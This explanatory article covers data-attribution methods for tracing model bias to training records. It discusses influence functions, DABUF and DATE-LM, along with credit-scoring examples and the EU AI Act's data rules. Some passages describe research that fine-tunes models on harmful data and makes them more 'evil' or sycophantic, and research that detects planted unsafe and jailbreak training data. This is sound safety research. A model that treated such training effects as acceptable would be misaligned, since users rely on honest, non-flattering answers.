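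| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

#### Removing the flagged examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models further on four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or incorrect solutions to math problems. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Another language model rated the models' answers for "evil" and for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement.

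Retraining without the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced both traits more reliably than retraining without those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. The vector filter worked well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes.

The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The simple vector filter gave the best result. A model trained on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest scored 67 for following instructions and 0.8 for evil. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little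 data was kept and better when more than 10% was kept.

Kowal and colleagues did not test stereotypes. To trace one, an analyst would need a direction that represents the stereotype itself, such as the assumption that nurses are women. A direction that represents only talk about gender could flag articles that challenge the stereotype as well as those that reinforce it.

### Finding biased text in a known mixture

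Nobody knows exactly which documents gave a pre-trained model its stereotypes, so most tests of tracing methods plant biased text and check whether the method can find it, as the f-INE experiment did with biased instructions. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, did this for gender bias. Their method, DABUF, works in three steps:

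1. Collect a small set of biased outputs from the model.
2. Calculate their combined gradient, and compare its direction with the gradient of each training example.
3. Remove the examples whose gradients align best with it, and retrain.

Random projection first reduces each gradient to 8,192 numbers, and step 2 then compares the gradients by cosine similarity. Long outputs give poor results because their harmless words outweigh the harmful ones. Pan and colleagues therefore started from confirmed unsafe training examples instead of the model's outputs when those outputs were long answers to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The outputs in the gender test were short enough to use directly.

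The training data contained 150 biased biographies among 10,000. Pan and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every biased biography ranks above all the others. A random ranking would score about 0.015 here. DABUF scored 0.474 and 0.530 on the two language models, while a comparison method based on text embeddings scored 0.089. After filtering and retraining, the gap between men and women fell from 0.08 to 0.02 in Gemma-2-9B but only from 0.16 to 0.14 in Llama-3-8B. Distinguishing the smaller drop from chance would require retraining with several random seeds. Even with good detection, the model may remain biased, because part of the gap may come from the original pre-training, which the filter doesn't change.

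A later version of this work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, reduces the contribution of harmless words to the representations of both the target texts and the training examples. It reports significantly better detection of gender bias and of attempts to bypass safeguards.

#### When harmless text looks like biased text

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that compares attribution methods on several practical tasks, including filtering out toxic and biased text. They hid between 66 and 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones, using three collections of unsafe examples. In a harder version, they added conversations in which the assistant refuses an unsafe request, such as one to explain how to treat women as they were treated under Taliban rule. Developers include such refusals to make models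 safer, so a filter should keep them.

The table gives the average AUPRC. The attribution methods used gradients from Llama-3.2-1B.

| Method | Unsafe and ordinary conversations | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.550 | 0.302 |
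| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Adding refusals sharply lowered the scores of all the attribution methods but barely affected the two classifiers. According to *DATE-LM*, the attribution methods ranked many refusals among the most suspicious examples because they resembled the unsafe conversations in style. Activation similarity, which doesn't estimate influence, did better than every gradient method here. The same pattern held for Llama-3.1-8B, where adding refusals lowered activation similarity's score from 0.989 to 0.585 and LESS's from 0.627 to 0.372. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation to run on that model in this setup.

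The classifiers had an advantage because their developers trained them to recognise unsafe content. They are a sensible first choice for filtering openly hateful conversations. But a list of newly elected scientists contains nothing offensive for such a classifier to detect, even if it strengthens a stereotype. The benchmark's data consist of unsafe chat replies, so its scores do not show how well any of these methods would find such inoffensive text.

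Even a perfect filter would have left most of the harmful behaviour in place. Llama-3.1-8B gave the most harmful kind of answer to 40.7% of one set of test prompts after training with the planted conversations, and to 32.0% after training without them. On the other two sets, the rate fell from 86% to 62% and from 60% to 56%.

*Probe based data attribution*, by the AI research company Goodfire, uses a more realistic test, a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. The behaviour arose in OLMo 2 during a post-training stage in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire ranked these pairs, then repeated the stage after either removing the top 30,000 or swapping their preferred and rejected answers. A similar test for stereotypes would be harder, because Yahia and colleagues' results suggest that the retraining would have to start near the beginning of pre-training.

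## What a traced subset does not prove

The influence of flagged records on a model's bias is not enough evidence that the records are themselves biased or false, or that the bias has no other cause. People often read such conclusions into an attribution, but some experiments contradict them.

### Influential text without the property

If a method flags a document as the source of a sexist answer, it is natural to expect sexism in the document. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this kind of expectation using grammar and facts, because a filter can pick out the sentences that contain a given construction or fact. They trained language models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, in four steps:

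1. Split the training text into the sentences that contain the property and all the others.
2. Train one model on all the text. Train a second, with the same starting parameters, without the sentences that contain the property.
3. Keep the test questions that only the first model gets right. It probably learned those answers from the sentences that the second model never saw.
4. Rank about five million training sentences by how much more they influence the correct answer than a wrong one, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

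Removing the sentences clearly affected the models' grammar. One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "I'm not playing anymore" than to "I'm playing anymore". Without the relevant sentences, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right. A second model still got 17.3% right, although its training text lacked the sentences that mention both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mention only one.

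The table shows the best result from three methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and a simple comparison of gradients.

| What the correct answer depends on | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", or "not" before "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| A fact, in a model trained on openly licensed text | 35% |
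| A fact, in the Wikipedia model | 26% |

The 26% is far better than chance, because few of the five million sentences mention both names in any one fact, but most of the top sentences for a fact still did not mention both. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while an ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences every time for "himself" and "herself". The methods also used a wrong answer that differs from the correct one only in the relevant property, which step 4 requires but an analyst often lacks. For "anymore" and "himself", influence on the correct answer alone was not a good enough guide.

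Influence functions may still have picked out useful sentences, because a sentence can teach a rule without being an example of it. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model choose "himself", because "his" also has to match "boy". Most of the top grammar sentences that lacked the full construction contained part of it. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences.

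The results for facts are harder to defend. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences contained only one of the two names, and 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives too much weight to a name in a very short text.

A publisher whose articles rank highest for a sexist answer may therefore have published nothing sexist, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misattribution could lead to unwarranted blame. Their percentages come from small models with one seed each, but they cite a study of larger ones. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

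### Accurate records can widen a gap

A bank can also mistake influential records for incorrect ones. Suppose its records show that 60 of 100 borrowers in group a repaid, compared with 40 of 100 in group b. A model that predicts each group's recorded repayment rate has a gap of 0.20 between the groups. Removing 20 of group b's defaults raises that group's rate to 40/80 = 0.50 and halves the gap, even if all the records are accurate.

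Those 20 people may really have defaulted, or they may have repaid and a prejudiced officer recorded defaults. The training data are identical in both cases, so any method that works only from the data will give the 20 records the same influence, −0.10. The remedy, however, depends on which case is true. Correcting false defaults raises group b's rate to 60/100 and closes the gap, but changing real ones would make the model overestimate how many people in group b repay.

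Accurate text can cause errors in language models too. The filtered Wikipedia model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but judging by its overall accuracy, it must have got about 160 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the loss of competing answers. A model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it, instead of Prague, as the capital of the Czech Republic. Similarly, the good-risk labels given to older people in Gopher's top credit patterns may all have been correct.

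A record can also score higher because it comes from a small group. Correcting one label changes the repayment rate by 0.10 in a group with 10 records, but by only 0.001 in a group with 1,000. A theoretical analysis by Yao and Liu suggests that influence functions tend to pick out people from poorly represented groups as well as people with wrong labels. A bank that treated high scores as proof of error would suspect its minority customers' records more often than the rest.

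Influence scores are still useful for finding errors. Yao and Liu deliberately corrupted the Adult data by flipping some people's labels and recording their race as white, and their method flagged the altered records with high precision. A high score is a good reason to check a borrower's file early, but the bank has to read the file to know whether it contains an error.

### Records that were never collected

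Attribution divides responsibility among the records a bank has, so it cannot assign any to missing records. Suppose a model estimates each district's repayment rate and approves applicants from districts where the estimate is above 50%. Most people in group b live in the northern district. If the bank lent to everyone there, 70% would repay, but its officers have approved only ten people, and six of them defaulted. The model therefore rejects the whole district.

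| Change to the northern records | Estimated repayment rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/10 = 0.40 | reject |
| Remove one default | 4/9 = 0.44 | reject |
| Remove three defaults | 4/7 = 0.57 | approve |
| Double the weight of all ten | 8/20 = 0.40 | reject |
| Add 90 new loans, 66 of them repaid | 70/100 = 0.70 | approve |

A search for the subset responsible would find three defaults, all accurately recorded, but it could not find the 90 loans missing from the data.

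Giving the northern records more weight does nothing here, because the ten loans contain no further information about the district. It could help in a model whose districts share parameters, such as a single income coefficient, because it would move those parameters towards values that suit the north. If the gap then narrowed, the bank would have reason to think its northern records were informative but too few. If the gap stayed the same, the bank would probably need different records, better labels or more information about each applicant.

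Before making a loan, the bank can also estimate how adding its record would change the model. The influence formula works for an added record if the formula's sign is reversed, but the bank has to guess the label. In the northern district, one more repaid loan would raise the estimate to 5/11 = 0.45, and one more default would lower it to 4/11 = 0.36. The bank can calculate both results in advance, but it has to make the loan to learn which label is right.

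Missing records affect the test data as well. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) points out that if biased decisions systematically censor the data, nobody can draw the representative sample that a fairness measure needs. The bank's held-out borrowers are all people it approved, so they include none of the good applicants it turned away. To include some, the bank could approve a small random sample of the people its model would reject. *Beyond Incompatibility* considers a similar remedy for a ranking system but judges the experiments prohibitively costly.

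*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that fairness studies surprisingly often drop small groups from their data or merge them into a single "other" group, in many cases for convenience. If a group is absent from both the training and the test data, attribution cannot show how the model treats it.

### Causes outside the training data

A decision threshold can create a gap in approval rates by itself. Suppose a model gives four applicants in group a repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in group b 0.9, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves three people from group a and two from group b, a gap of 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.65 or lowering it to 0.4 closes the gap without changing any training record or parameter. An influence analysis at 0.5 would still produce a list of suspicious records, because some records will have lowered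 the score of the applicant at 0.45.

The training objective also matters. On the CelebA photographs, a different training method more than doubled worst-group accuracy. Yao and Liu also name the model's architecture as a factor and quote two Meta researchers, Bogen and Corbett-Davies (2021), who add missing features and a badly chosen target. For example, if a bank trains its model to predict profit instead of repayment, the model may reject people who repay early and so pay little interest, even if every profit figure in the training data is correct. Loan officers can also add bias after the model's prediction by overruling rejections more often for one group than for the other.

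Yao and Liu study training data because, they argue, a model is unlikely to be fair if its training samples are biased. That is a good reason to examine the data first, but it doesn't prove that a gap came from the records whose removal narrows it. Removing them may compensate for something else. If the real problem is the bank's threshold, deleting records could close the gap this quarter, but the gap could return as soon as the bank changes the threshold.

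Murata and colleagues call their comparison "counterfactual" only because it compares a model trained with a group of images to one trained without it. They distinguish this from a claim based on a structural causal model, which sets out how each variable affects the others.

### Another measure can find another subset

Even if the data are at fault, the part that looks responsible depends on how the analyst divides people into groups. Suppose the four groups in this table are the same size.

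| Approval rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 60% | 40% |
| 45 or over | 40% | 60% |

Men and women both have an approval rate of 50%, and so do younger and older people, so an analyst who compares the sexes or the age groups finds no gap to trace. But comparing younger men with younger women shows a gap of 20 percentage points, and the analyst would then look for records that lowered younger women's scores.

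The result of a trace also depends on the fairness metric and the benchmark. The bank's original 200 decisions had a gap of 0.20 under statistical parity and none under equal opportunity. Removing Reddit from a language model's training text moved its race scores in opposite directions on two benchmarks. With only one run of each kind, the choice of seed can also change which subset looks worst.

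The subset found can also depend on how influence is defined. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a subset by how much less certain a prediction becomes without it. This favours records that resolve uncertainty over records with noisy labels, so the method would probably be poor at finding false defaults. Its scores for single examples agree with those of influence functions, but it selects more varied subsets.

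*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) examined the effects of discarding data based on Shapley values and similar estimates of its value. In one set of tests, it compared the treatment of men and women after keeping either the most valuable 80% of the records or the least valuable 80%. Fairness generally got worse in both cases. If low-value records had caused the unfairness, discarding them should have helped. The effect on each group's share of the data also varied with the valuation method and how the researchers had filled in missing entries.

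"Removing this branch's records narrows the parity gap by 0.06" is a precise claim about one metric, one test population and one training recipe, and an analyst can check it by retraining the model. Shortening it to "this branch causes the bias" is misleading. The broader claim is more credible if the same branch stands out under several reasonable metrics and group divisions that the analyst chose before seeing the results.

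### What an outside examiner needs

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that people can tamper with attributions, so a bank's own analysis is weaker evidence than an independent check. But an outside examiner would need things that the bank may not want to share or may not have.

| What the examiner needs | Purpose | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
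| Training records and their sources | defining and removing subsets | the developer |
| Parameters, ideally with checkpoints | estimating influence | the developer |
| Training code and settings | retraining | the developer |
| Group membership of the test population | measuring the gap | often nobody |
| Original files | telling errors from accurate records | whoever collected the data |

Outsiders can study OLMo 2 and Pythia because the developers released the training text and checkpoints along with the finished models. If a company releases only a model's parameters, outsiders can measure the model's bias but cannot trace it to the company's data.

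Even developers have trouble with group labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) considers audits that compare ways of reducing bias and recommend one. The recommendation may change when some people's race or sex is unknown, but it may also change between two audits with complete labels and different random seeds, so the paper compares the two kinds of change. In five cases from one benchmark, a reported rate shrank or reversed once the paper supplied the missing context.

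Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of systems it classes as high-risk, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness, to examine their training, validation and test data for bias. The text as amended in July 2026, available on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers possible biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That description fits a bank that retrains its model on its own past decisions.

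They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 doesn't require anyone to trace an unfair outcome to a subset, but its rule on data gaps covers the missing northern loans, which attribution would overlook.

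These duties do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both dates reflect the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Under the amended rules, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

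The Act gives regulators much more access than it gives the public. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, developers must give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data they need for their work. For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. An authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Article 74 does not separately list the model's parameters, but an authority with the data and code could retrain the model. Public bodies that enforce equality law can request information and documentation through the market surveillance authority. These articles give independent researchers no comparable right.

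Data on ethnicity, religion and health are subject to stricter rules than data on sex and age. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed developers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The European Union extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, because their actions can also cause bias. A bank can therefore begin checking for ethnic bias before Article 10 applies to it. But it may not let other parties, including independent researchers, see the ethnicity data. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so a later examiner could not repeat the measurement with the same labels.
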